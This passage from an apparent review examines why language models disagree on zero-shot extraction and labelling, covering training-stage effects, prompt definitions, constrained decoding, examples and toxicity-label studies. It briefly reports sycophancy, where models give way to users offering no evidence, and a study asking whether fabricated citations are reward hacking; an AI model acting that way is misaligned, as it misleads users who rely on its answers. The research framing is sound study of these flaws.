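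| Possible explanation | Base 1, recipe 1 (model A) | Base 1, recipe 2 | Base 2, recipe 1 | Base 2, recipe 2 (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the base model | 60% | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Mostly the recipe | 60% | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Only the combination | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

In the first row, changing the base model lowers the rate by 35 points and changing the recipe lowers it by 5. The second row reverses those figures. In the third, the rate falls only when both are changed together. If the third row were true, the gap could not be divided into a share from pretraining and a share from human feedback.

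### The experiment that would separate them

In the ideal experiment, researchers would pretrain base models on several corpora, keeping the architecture, size and tokenizer the same, then put every base model through every post-training recipe. They would run all the finished models on the same notes with the same prompt and software.

They would also need to repeat each kind of training with different random seeds, which set the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. With four corpora, three pretraining seeds, four recipes and two post-training seeds, the grid would need 12 base models and 96 finished ones.

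In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same post-training to small base models from 25 corpora, with three pretraining runs per corpus, each using a different seed. Which requests a model refused depended much more on the run than on the corpus. A behaviour that can be traced to the base model may therefore come from the pretraining seed rather than the training data.

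Pretraining is the expensive part of the grid, but researchers can test the effect of particular documents without repeating all of it. *Rewriting History* (2025) proposes changing selected batches of a model's pretraining data and retraining from a checkpoint saved just before those batches. To test why a model invented potassium chloride in the discharge note, for example, researchers could remove texts that mention it alongside furosemide and see whether the retrained model still adds it. This works only for models with a public corpus, public checkpoints and a fully documented training procedure.

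Isolating the effect of human feedback also requires care, because post-training includes much more than feedback. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at several stages of training. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate of made-up ones in post-trained models but not in the three original base models. The effect of the request differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. A reward for answers that look well sourced could explain this, but so could learning to follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes that showing the reward is the cause would require changing it during training.

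### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) came closest to a crossed design. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets: Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks, and Tulu-2, which consists of conversations. Each base model normally goes with one of these datasets, so they used both the original and the swapped pairings. They trained each combination with three seeds, which gave 12 models.

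They scored each model on 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to neutral and loaded versions of a question. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a factory's test equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The loaded version first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the loaded wording made no systematic difference.

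The 32 scores place each model at a point in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases lie close together. Itzhak and colleagues measured how well these points separated when grouped by base model or by instruction data. For a model whose average distance is *a* to its own group and *b* to the other group, the silhouette score is:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a separate score for each scenario.

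| Models and scores | Grouped by base model | Grouped by instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario | 0.096 | 0.014 |

Grouping models by base model works better than grouping them by instruction data every time, but all the scores are low. In the first row, models with different base models were on average only about 12% further apart than models that shared one. The difference for instruction data was about 4%. The groups therefore overlap heavily, and the base model explains only part of the variation.

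Some of the remaining variation is due to chance. Three OLMo models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status quo bias, while their scores on a general knowledge test differed by about one point. Someone comparing only one pair of models could easily have identified the wrong cause.

The Llama 2 and Mistral result comes from six models that other groups had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It is a useful check on the main experiment, which used LoRA, a method that trains a relatively small set of added parameters and may change a model less than full fine-tuning. The six models were fully fine-tuned and showed the same pattern. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

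All of this is evidence about SFT, not RLHF, because the controlled experiment had no preference stage. Differences in pretraining corpora may not explain why OLMo and T5 have different biases, because the models also differ in architecture and size.

### Two recipes on one base model

AlDahoul and Zaki found an effect that varied with the training recipe instead. They gave models social media posts containing claims that professional fact-checkers had rated, along with a made-up profile of the poster, and asked whether each claim was true. The researchers measured whether the models answered "false" more often when the poster had a lower-status job, such as line cook, than when the poster had a higher-status one, such as accountant.

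Two of the models started from the same Llama 3.1 70B base. One had Meta's post-training and the other had the open Tülu 3 recipe. Changes are measured on the probit scale, which stretches probabilities so that changes near 0% and 100% count for more. Near 50%, a change of 0.01 on this scale is about 0.4 percentage points.

| Change in the job effect since the base model | Probit units |
|---|---|
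| Meta's recipe, finished model | −0.002 |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | +0.012 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | +0.016 |
| Tülu 3, finished model | +0.021 |

The final Tülu 3 effect has an interval of 0.007 to 0.036, which accounts for how training also shifts a model's reactions to irrelevant details such as the poster's star sign. The effect is less than one percentage point. More than half of it was present after SFT, before any training on preference data, so most of it did not come from RLHF.

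The same thing happened in OLMo-2 32B, which has a different base but shares post-training data with Tülu 3. Its base model was slightly lenient towards posters with lower-status jobs but became slightly suspicious of them after SFT. A simple classifier could recover the poster's job from the model's internal state almost perfectly at every stage, so training had changed how that information affected the answer. The French legal experiment found a similar gap between the information in a model's internal state and how the model uses it.

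This comparison of recipes is clean but narrow. The prompts contained four worked examples, there was only one training run per recipe, and the OLMo-2 effect almost vanished when the profile listed the job on a card instead of in a short biography. AlDahoul and Zaki also searched all 866,138 SFT conversations behind the OLMo-2 model without finding the source of the effect, which they suspect is many small influences combined.

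Post-training recipes can have much larger effects on style. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Llama 3.1 8B in forum conversations. When replying to the same model, the version with Meta's post-training hedged in 40% of its replies, two Tülu 3 versions in 28% and 29%, and a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 20%. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers detected hedging with a list of phrases, whose results agreed only modestly with an AI judge's on these replies (kappa 0.38).

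### Testing both causes on the same labels

Guo and Yuan (2026) looked at both causes in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In label collapse, a model gives nearly every text the same label, regardless of its content.

LLaDA-Base and LLaDA-Instruct share their pretraining, so the difference between them comes from fine-tuning on conversations. The third model, iLLaDA, was pretrained separately on 12 trillion tokens, compared with LLaDA's 2.3 trillion. The table shows how often each model chose the first label of a pair when the prompt contained eight examples. The first label was correct for half of the texts.

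| Labels | LLaDA-Base | LLaDA-Instruct | iLLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | 89% | 90% | 50% |
| safe / unsafe | 35% | 30% | 0% |
| true / false | 41% | 96% | 0% |
| large / small | 100% | 51% | 62% |

Changing the pretraining removed the collapse on "positive" and "negative", while fine-tuning made almost no difference to those labels. Fine-tuning created a collapse on "true" and "false" and removed one on "large" and "small". Changing the pretraining also helped with some labels and made others worse. Because the two causes affected different words, it isn't useful to call either one larger overall.

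The comparison of pretraining is the weaker half of the study. Guo and Yuan acknowledge that iLLaDA's corpus, scale and training procedure all changed together, but they still attribute one of the improvements to the corpus. The examples in the prompt also make the results harder to apply to zero-shot work. With no examples, iLLaDA gave "safe" an average probability of 0.61, but with four or more it never chose that label. Still, in 33 of 45 cases of collapse across five models, the model already favoured the same label with no examples, so many of these preferences probably exist in zero-shot use too.

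### How all these results can hold

These studies measured different things. Itzhak and colleagues compared overall patterns across 32 biases, and such a pattern can follow the base model even if several individual biases follow the recipe. AlDahoul and Zaki saw a mixture in their own data when they added a political party to the poster's profile in a secondary analysis. Training changed the effect of the party label in the same direction in both Llama-based models and in the opposite direction in OLMo-2. The party effect therefore seemed to follow the base model, while the job effect followed the recipe.

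A model's average behaviour and its behaviour on particular items can also have different origins. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence, through 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. They gave each model a moral verdict as if it were the model's own first answer, had the user disagree, and measured how often the model changed the verdict.

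In most model lines, models already gave way to pressure before post-training, which raised or lowered the average modestly. But the base model was a poor predictor of which of the 240 scenarios would make the finished model give way. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting this from the checkpoint after DPO removed 85% of the error left after accounting for the model's answers without pressure. Predicting it from a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%.

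The base model was a much better guide for the five OLMo-3 models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. How much of a base model's pattern survives seems to depend on the training that follows. Itzhak's figures are loosely consistent with this, since the base model's advantage over instruction data shrank when the researchers scored individual scenarios instead of whole biases.

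In extraction, two models post-trained differently from the same base model could leave the same share of fields empty, but not the same fields. Comparing only their overall rates of empty fields would then suggest that post-training hardly mattered, even though comparing individual records would suggest that it mattered a lot.

The two causes also affect each other. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so the reward can carry traces of pretraining too, even though the log-odds formula makes the earlier model and the reward look separate.

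*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same human preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". The researchers found the same difference in the base models' word probabilities. They then trained their own reward models and found that more preference data narrowed the gap. About 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and a third family, Qwen. Reward models trained on identical human feedback could therefore still favor different answers because their base models differ.

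Even the boundary between the stages is unclear. Developers now include instructions and answers in the later part of pretraining. When OLMo-3 7B began training on this material, Huang and Cai's measure of the model's tendency to give way to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. The change happened during pretraining, but the text that seems to have caused it resembles post-training data.

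### Could ambiguous text explain the disagreement instead?

Models might also differ because the text has no single right answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with yes/no labels from 14 political science studies. The three labelled 100 texts per study themselves, without discussing them, and gave the same instructions to 13 models. They then held out one person at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on its label, and ambiguous otherwise.

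In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models matched the held-out person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so the models did only moderately better than chance on texts that divided people.

The models also disagreed more with each other on those texts. The measure of disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of models that answer "yes", so it is 0 when the models all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 where they didn't.

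Those averages make ambiguity look like the main explanation, but unanimous texts were much more common. With three people and two labels, one of the three pairs still agrees on a split text. If *u* is the share of unanimous texts, then:

average agreement between pairs of people = u + (1 − u) / 3

Average agreement in the more reliable studies was about 0.87, so *u* is about 0.81. Multiplying each share of texts by its disagreement score gives 0.81 × 0.075 = 0.061 for unanimous texts and 0.19 × 0.250 = 0.048 for split ones. By this rough estimate, about 56% of the disagreement between models fell on texts that all three people labelled the same way. The same calculation gives about 38% for the less reliable studies.

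Not all of that remainder is due to differences in corpora or feedback. Three people can agree on an ambiguous text by chance. The 13 models also range from the small, older Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, and some of the disagreement surely comes from weaker models making mistakes that stronger ones avoid. On the other hand, the three coders had no practice on the tasks, so some of their disagreements may have been mistakes on clear texts.

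The instructions can be ambiguous, as can the text. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

Ambiguity in a text can't fully explain why two models disagree about it. Both models receive the same words, so if their answers differ consistently across repeated runs, the models or the way they are run must differ too. As in the smoking example, an unclear text only makes it easier for a small difference in training to change the answer. The cases in the French legal experiment were hard enough to divide experts, but their difficulty doesn't explain why the larger Llama model answered "yes" nearly four times as often as the smaller one.

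## What can a better prompt correct?

A better prompt should correct disagreements caused by instructions that leave a choice open. For example, if the prompt doesn't specify what to write when a note doesn't mention smoking, each model uses its own default, and one clear rule can replace those defaults. Such a rule doesn't help when a model misreads a dose, because that error doesn't come from a gap in the instructions.

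Extraction studies mostly fit this principle. Definitions and examples helped most where the researchers' conventions were hard to guess, while general advice such as "think step by step" usually changed accuracy by only a few points. Most of these studies scored models against a reference, not against each other, so their evidence on agreement is indirect. But two highly accurate models can't disagree often, so raising both models' accuracy far enough must also make them agree on most answers.

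The original prompt for the note about the man with pneumonia contained only four fields and their permitted values. The additions below are invented, like the note.

### Define each field

> The main reason for admission is the condition that made hospital care necessary. A smoker is someone who currently smokes tobacco. A patient needs help at home if they can't wash, dress or eat without another person's help. Discharge drugs are all the drugs the patient should take after leaving.

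Defining each field in the prompt should remove disagreements about what its name means. Model B treated the daughter's visit as evidence that the patient needed help at home, but a visit alone doesn't meet the field's definition.

In *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to extract data on lymphedema, a chronic swelling, from the notes of 2,858 patients. Zero-shot prompts were more than 90% accurate on most fields, but only 78% on compressive wraps and 82% on pneumatic pumps. The model had applied the wrong definitions of wraps, pumps, surgery and trauma. Some of the right definitions were hard to guess. For example, "surgery" included vein procedures but not wound cleaning.

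The researchers reworded the instructions for some of these fields and added examples for others. In a later check on 50 patients, the values for wraps and pumps always matched the summaries the model had worked from. When checked against the original notes for 25 of those patients, the wrap values were correct for all 25 and the pump values for 23. The researchers had also changed which text the model read for some fields, so the new prompts may not fully explain these results.

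An older experiment isolates the effect of definitions better. In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on extraction datasets, with and without the human annotators' guidelines. On new datasets, the average F1 was 42.3 without guidelines and 55.3 with them. On the datasets used in training, guidelines made almost no difference (73.3 without, 73.0 with), presumably because the model had already learned their conventions from labelled data.

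The gains depended on what the definition said. F1 for "trailer" in a film dataset rose from 0 to 76.4 once the guidelines defined a trailer as a short promotional video. F1 for "miscellaneous", defined only as anything that fits no other category, rose from 1.1 to 5.2. Sainz and colleagues trained their model to follow guidelines because models of the time often ignored guidelines given in a prompt. Current models follow written rules much better, but a vague definition still leaves the choice to the model.

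### Say what to write when the note is silent

> Answer "yes" or "no" only if the note states it. Otherwise, answer not_documented. List only drugs that the note names.

This should resolve the disagreement over the smoking field and rule out the inference about the daughter and the invented potassium chloride. The gain could be large, because merging "no" with not_documented removed more than two-thirds of the disagreements between Murin's prompts. However, Murin's schema already defined the three values this way, so a written rule doesn't ensure that models apply it consistently.

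Telling a model when to leave a field open is more effective than merely allowing it to. Fisher's prompt asked for the stage of the disease from 0 to 3, or 9 if the model was unsure. Doctors had recorded the stage explicitly in only 13 of 100 notes the researchers checked. In the last step of the pipeline, the model added a stage 11 times when its source text gave none, and three of those stages were wrong. The model may have inferred a stage with confidence from the description of the swelling. If so, the instruction to answer 9 when unsure didn't apply. Fisher and colleagues decided that the extra stages were useful enough to keep.

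A stricter instruction doesn't always work either. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (Rathore, Ray and Kumar, 2025) tested six models on 1,530 sentences about making zeolites, which are porous materials used as industrial catalysts. The models had to find each step (such as stirring), the words that signalled it, and details such as temperature. The prompt told them to extract only explicitly stated information, but they still added details the text didn't state. One model labelled "then" in "and then stirred" as the duration of a step.

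### Choose between several values

> If several conditions required hospital care, give the one that appears first in the note. If a dose changed during the stay, give the dose at discharge.

Both models should now give pneumonia as the reason for admission. But the rule is arbitrary, so if heart failure was the real reason, the models would agree on the wrong answer.

No study seems to have tested this kind of rule on its own. The case for it comes from errors it might have prevented, such as when Gemini recorded the lower of two velocities in the metals paper and Claude recorded the upper. Changing the schema can sometimes remove the need to choose. Fisher and colleagues used separate fields for a patient's first and most recent disease stage, so the model didn't have to pick one. The discharge schema could ask for a list of all the reasons for admission.

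### Fix the units and the format

> Return the discharge drugs as a list with one entry per drug. Give the current generic name, the dose in milligrams and the number of doses per day.

This should remove the difference between "frusemide" and "furosemide" and turn Model B's single line into a list. The note already gives every dose in milligrams, so the models don't need to convert units. For tasks that do require conversion, *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) advises against asking for it unless several examples show how to do it.

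Models differ in how well they follow requests about format. When Romanov and Niederer asked for a plain list of reagents with no explanation, ChatGPT-5.4 always complied, but Claude Opus 4.6 added commentary in at least half of its runs.

Software can enforce a format that a prompt can only request. In constrained decoding, before each token is chosen, the software blocks any token that would break the schema, so the smoking field can contain only one of its three permitted values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation for one such feature, states that the model won't omit a required field or use a value outside the permitted list. The exceptions include refusals and answers that reach the length limit.

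These guarantees cover structure, not content. If a schema requires an answer for smoking but permits only "yes" and "no", enforcement makes the model choose one even when the note is silent. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks and found both the benefit and the limit:

- Without enforcement, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema. With it, all of them did.
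- Two models had written prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers. Enforcement corrected every one.
- One task required a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without enforcement, because the schema accepted a single action.
- Another model produced both actions under enforcement, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models also produce well-formed records with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), 99.3% of GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the reference. Exact matching overstates how many values are wrong. The researchers also work for a company whose own model is in the comparison.

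Enforcement can also fail on complicated schemas. *ExtractBench* compared ordinary prompts with the enforced modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using six models from 2025. Valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 (51%) with ordinary prompts to 77 (37%) with enforcement. Most of the drop came from one résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs with ordinary prompts but was rejected as unsupported by all three providers' enforced modes.

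The effect on accuracy varied for schemas that the providers accepted. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. These figures are rough because they come from only ten agreements and six papers.

Simpler forms cause less trouble. In *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?* (2026), an enforced schema produced the right format for all four types of eye report, while a prompt alone achieved 100% on three types and 90% on the fourth. *Lot Machine* (2026) found that enforcement slightly improved accuracy for most models extracting from auction catalogues. Its compressed models, run on local computers, produced no valid JSON without enforcement.

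Some researchers worry that a strict format interferes with a model's reasoning. Letting the model reason freely first may avoid this. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tried this on a letter puzzle, enforcing the format only for the final answer, and accuracy with JSON answers rose by one to three points.

### Ask for a supporting quotation

> For each value, copy the words in the note that support it.

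If the prompt asked for a supporting quotation from the note, Model B would have nothing to copy for potassium chloride. For help at home, it could copy only the sentence about the daughter, so a reader could see that the "yes" was an inference. A program can also check that the quotation appears in the note. Romanov and Niederer recommend quotations because they are easy to verify and, in their view, make models less likely to invent information.

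One of Rathore's prompts had the model review its first answer and check, among other things, that the extracted text appeared word for word in the sentence. For most models, this raised the F1 for details such as temperatures and amounts by only one to three points. Text can pass the word-for-word check without supporting the extracted value. For example, "then" would pass because it appears in the sentence about stirring, even though it isn't a duration.

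### Add one or two examples

An example note reads, "Lives alone. Wife's sister visits on Sundays. Discharged on ramipril 5 mg daily." Its record lists "smoker" and "needs help at home" as not_documented, and "discharge drugs" as [ramipril, 5 mg, 1 per day].

An example shows how several rules apply at once, including the rule for answer length, but a prompt that contains an example is no longer zero-shot.

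The zeolite study shows where examples help. Its zero-shot prompt already defined all 16 kinds of step and 13 kinds of detail, and another version added two or three worked examples. The table gives F1 for two of the tasks.

| Model | Kind of step, no examples | Kind of step, with examples | Signal words, no examples | Signal words, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 86.5 | 24.6 | 79.8 |
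| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 61.7 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.5 | 85.4 | 70.4 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek (reasoning) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.2 | 83.5 |

For the signal words, the annotators wanted only "added" or "stirred", but models often returned most of a clause, such as "stirred for 15 min". A few examples made the convention clear and brought the four models within eight points of each other. When models classified the kind of step, the definitions had already made the categories clear, and examples lowered every model's score by one or two points. More detailed definitions in a separate request for each step helped little overall, which also suggests that the remaining errors had other causes.

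Examples don't always help. Jang, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons*, asked six models to extract the medical terms that matter most to a patient from 90 hospital notes. Adding two randomly chosen examples to the prompt gave no clear advantage. The examples seemed to make GPT-5-mini less wordy, since its F1 rose from 0.145 to 0.245 under a measure that penalises extra words but hardly changed under one that ignores them. DeepSeek 8B's score on the stricter measure fell from 0.409 to 0.334.

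The choice of examples may matter as much as the number. Romanov and Niederer recommend varied examples, including some with missing values. They warn that if every example contains a temperature of 37 °C, a model may return 37 °C for a document that gives no temperature.

### Prompts that add no information about the task

General instructions to think harder or check the answer don't define a field or specify which value to choose. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested two such instructions on 36 studies of sepsis treatment, using ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in mid-2024. Newer models have since replaced all three.

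The researchers gave each model three prompts: a plain prompt, the same prompt preceded by "Let's think step by step", and a self-reflection version that asked the model to find problems in its answer and improve it. They ran every combination of model and prompt in three sessions. Each session covered 504 background items, such as study design and patient characteristics, and 208 outcomes, such as deaths in each group. Two reviewers compared the answers with data that people had extracted.

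With the plain prompt, ChatGPT's answers on background items were error-free 81.6% of the time, Claude's 92.4% and Gemini's 90.2%. The other two prompts changed these figures by at most 3.4 points. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was right.

The models differed much more on outcomes, which required correct numbers. With the plain prompt, Claude was right on 80.7%, ChatGPT on 64.4% and Gemini on 27.8%. Self-reflection raised Gemini to 63.0%, by far the largest effect of any prompt in the study. The estimates are imprecise because there were only three sessions, and the 95% intervals for Gemini's two figures overlap (3.8% to 51.7% and 41.3% to 84.6%).

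Most errors on outcomes were omissions. The table shows how many of the article's reported outcomes each model left out in the first session.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 62 | 63 | 77 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 126 | 73 |

Asking for a review roughly halved Gemini's omissions but increased those of the other two models. The full error counts for that session imply that the accuracy gap between the best and worst models shrank from about 54 points to 21, mostly because Gemini improved but partly because Claude got worse.

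Gemini's result is an exception to the principle that a prompt helps by settling an open choice. The request for a review added no information about sepsis or the fields. It may have made the model finish a task it had stopped too early, which is a problem of incomplete work more than of misunderstanding. Newer models that reason before answering may gain less from such a request.

Random variation makes small effects hard to detect. With the same prompt, a model's outcome answers matched across sessions only 45% to 66% of the time. Oami and colleagues used the companies' websites, where they couldn't control temperature or the exact model version. Self-reflection took about twice as long or longer in most cases. None of the prompts added definitions or rules for choosing between values, so the study can't show how much those would have helped.

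Broader comparisons differ on how much prompting matters. According to Singh and colleagues, *LLMStructBench* (2026) found that prompting strategy mattered more than model size across 22 models. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) found that, for medical reports, the task mattered more than either. Both findings could be true if some schemas leave much more unspecified than others.

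### Put the question before or after the document

The position of the question can change how models interpret it. Romanov and Niederer gave three models a 2,671-word methods section and asked, "What protocol was used for creating iVSMCs suitable for tissue engineering?" (iVSMCs are a kind of muscle cell.) They wanted the protocol for creating the cells, but the section also described one for using them in tissue engineering.

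When the question came before the document, the models consistently gave the intended protocol. When the question came after the document, ChatGPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 10 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Asking the models to review their answers raised these counts to 3, 10 and 9, respectively.

All three models moved in the same direction, so the order mostly affected which reading they agreed on. A clearer question might have worked as well as a different order. The result contradicts Google's advice to put the main request last, but it comes from one ambiguous question about one document. An extraction team would need to test both orders on its own notes.

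### Does a good prompt carry over to another model?

A prompt that suits one model can make another worse. The best evidence from extraction is Jang's comparison of two zero-shot prompts. The general prompt asked for important medical terms. The structured prompt, which was closer to the physicians' original task, asked for key conditions and then the drugs for each. The table gives F1 for up to ten terms per note, where an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference term.

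| Model | General prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.505 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.496 | 0.336 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.443 | 0.328 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.401 | 0.349 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.368 | 0.358 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.304 |

The structured prompt lowered five scores and raised one, BioMistral's, but that improvement disappeared under the measure that penalises extra words. The prompt also brought the models' scores closer together, mainly by lowering the higher ones. Choosing the most important terms is partly a matter of judgement, and the physicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.51), so the results may not apply to a field such as a drug dose, which requires less judgement.

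Other studies have taken prompts that an automated procedure tuned for one model and given them to others. None of these tests involved extraction, and the results are mixed:

- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 reduced it and two made no difference.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4% on a test of whether one statement follows from another. About 90% of individual answers stayed the same.
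- In *PMPO* (2025), a prompt tuned on a 32-billion-parameter model raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a navigation puzzle to 86%, compared with 80% for the prompt tuned on Llama itself. The same prompt gave a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 58%, compared with 77% for its own.

Prompts with examples may transfer between models more easily. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened such prompts separately for six models and found that most still worked on the other models, but one shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none of them.

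If a team refines its prompt on Claude and then runs it on GPT, some of the disagreement between the models may come from the prompt fitting Claude better. Murin makes a related point about people. If two prompts for the same schema give different values for a field, that field would probably change again if another engineer rewrote the instructions. Testing each revision on all the models, with more than one wording, would show which rules reduce disagreement and which only suit the model the team started with.

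## What can a prompt not correct, and why?

A prompt rarely changes an answer that a model gives with high confidence, and an instruction that corrects some answers can make others wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from annotation. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to label toxic comments and found that fuller prompts corrected only about a third of the models' errors. Further training on a task can correct many of the errors that prompts don't, but no method can recover an answer that isn't in the text.

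### Five definitions of a toxic comment

People define toxicity differently, so toxicity is a good test of whether a model follows the definition in its prompt. Casanova's five main datasets contain tweets, game chat, comments on Fox News articles and forum posts, each with its own definition. Under the definitions of hate speech, an insult counts only if it targets someone's identity, such as their race or religion. The game-chat definition also covers ordinary insults between players.

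The researchers gave each model 1,000 comments from each dataset at temperature zero. A bare prompt named the task and nothing else. The other prompts added one of these:

- the dataset's own definition
- four worked examples, with or without the definition
- examples that an automated optimiser chose, with or without the definition
- a definition from a different dataset, to see what a wrong definition does

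Casanova and colleagues use "zero-shot" only for the bare prompt, although a prompt with a definition and no examples is also zero-shot in the usual sense. None of the models is newer than January 2025, so current models may respond better to instructions.

### Matching a model's concept to the definition

The researchers first tested whether models do better when they already understand "toxic" the way the dataset does. They asked each model to describe the concept in its own words, then measured how close this description was to the dataset's definition. For this they used six sentence encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and averaged the six scores.

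This analysis added a sixth dataset, for a total of 54 pairs of model and dataset. The raw correlation between the score and accuracy was 0.74, but much of that came from differences between datasets. The forum posts, for instance, were the hardest to label and also had the definition least like the models' descriptions. Controlling for the dataset reduced the correlation to 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.62. Within a dataset, models whose descriptions were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, but the match explains only about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

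Memorising the comments didn't seem to make models more accurate. The researchers showed each model the first 40% of a comment, asked it to continue, and compared its continuation with the real ending using three measures. After controlling for the dataset, the correlations between these measures and accuracy were between −0.15 and −0.19.

All of this evidence is correlational, and a stronger model might write better descriptions and also label better for unrelated reasons. Still, the check is easy to run because it needs no labelled data. An extraction team could ask each model what "needs help at home" means before processing any notes, and treat two very different replies as a warning. How well such replies predict extraction errors is unknown.

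### Counting rescues and corruptions

The rescue rate is the share of wrong answers that a fuller prompt corrects, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Together they determine the change in accuracy:

**change in accuracy = error rate × rescue rate − accuracy × corruption rate**

The error rate and accuracy on the right are those under the bare prompt. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 80.3% with the bare prompt and 82.0% with the dataset's definition, a gain of 1.7 points. (For the six models in the main statistical analysis, the gain was 2.2 points.)

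The definition changed 11.3% of the answers. With only two labels, every changed answer is either a rescue or a corruption, so the two must add up to 11.3 points and differ by 1.7. That gives about 6.5 points of rescues and 4.8 of corruptions. For 1,000 comments:

| | Before | Changed by the definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 197 | 65 corrected | rescue rate 33% |
| Right answers | 803 | 48 spoiled | corruption rate 6% |

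The definition raised the number of right answers from 803 to 820. It corrected a third of the errors, but accuracy rose by less than two points because the definition also made some right answers wrong, and there were initially four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

The same rates would make a more accurate model worse. If a model were right 95% of the time, adding the definition would gain 1.7 points of accuracy from corrected errors and lose 5.7 points from spoiled right answers. A stronger model would probably have a lower corruption rate. Still, a team that tests a new prompt only on the notes the model previously got wrong would miss any corruptions.

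Casanova's overall rescue rate of 34.8% pools all the fuller prompts, including those with wrong definitions, so it doesn't estimate the rate for the best prompt. The rate for individual models ranged from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for the much smaller Mistral Small 24B. With a definition of hate speech from one of the Twitter datasets, Mistral Small corrected 73.7% of its errors on the other datasets, but it also changed 21.0% of its right answers to wrong ones. At its average starting accuracy of 78%, the corrections and new errors would almost exactly cancel out.

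Prompts can help much more on other tasks. The researchers also tested the models on detecting irony and on telling opinions from facts, where the bare prompt averaged only 65.1% accuracy. A definition raised it to 68.5% and worked examples to 78.8%. The examples corrected 45.0% of the errors, and the identity implies that they made only about 3% of the right answers wrong. They may have shown the models a convention that the name of the task didn't convey, as examples did for the signal words in the zeolite study.

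### Automated prompt optimisation

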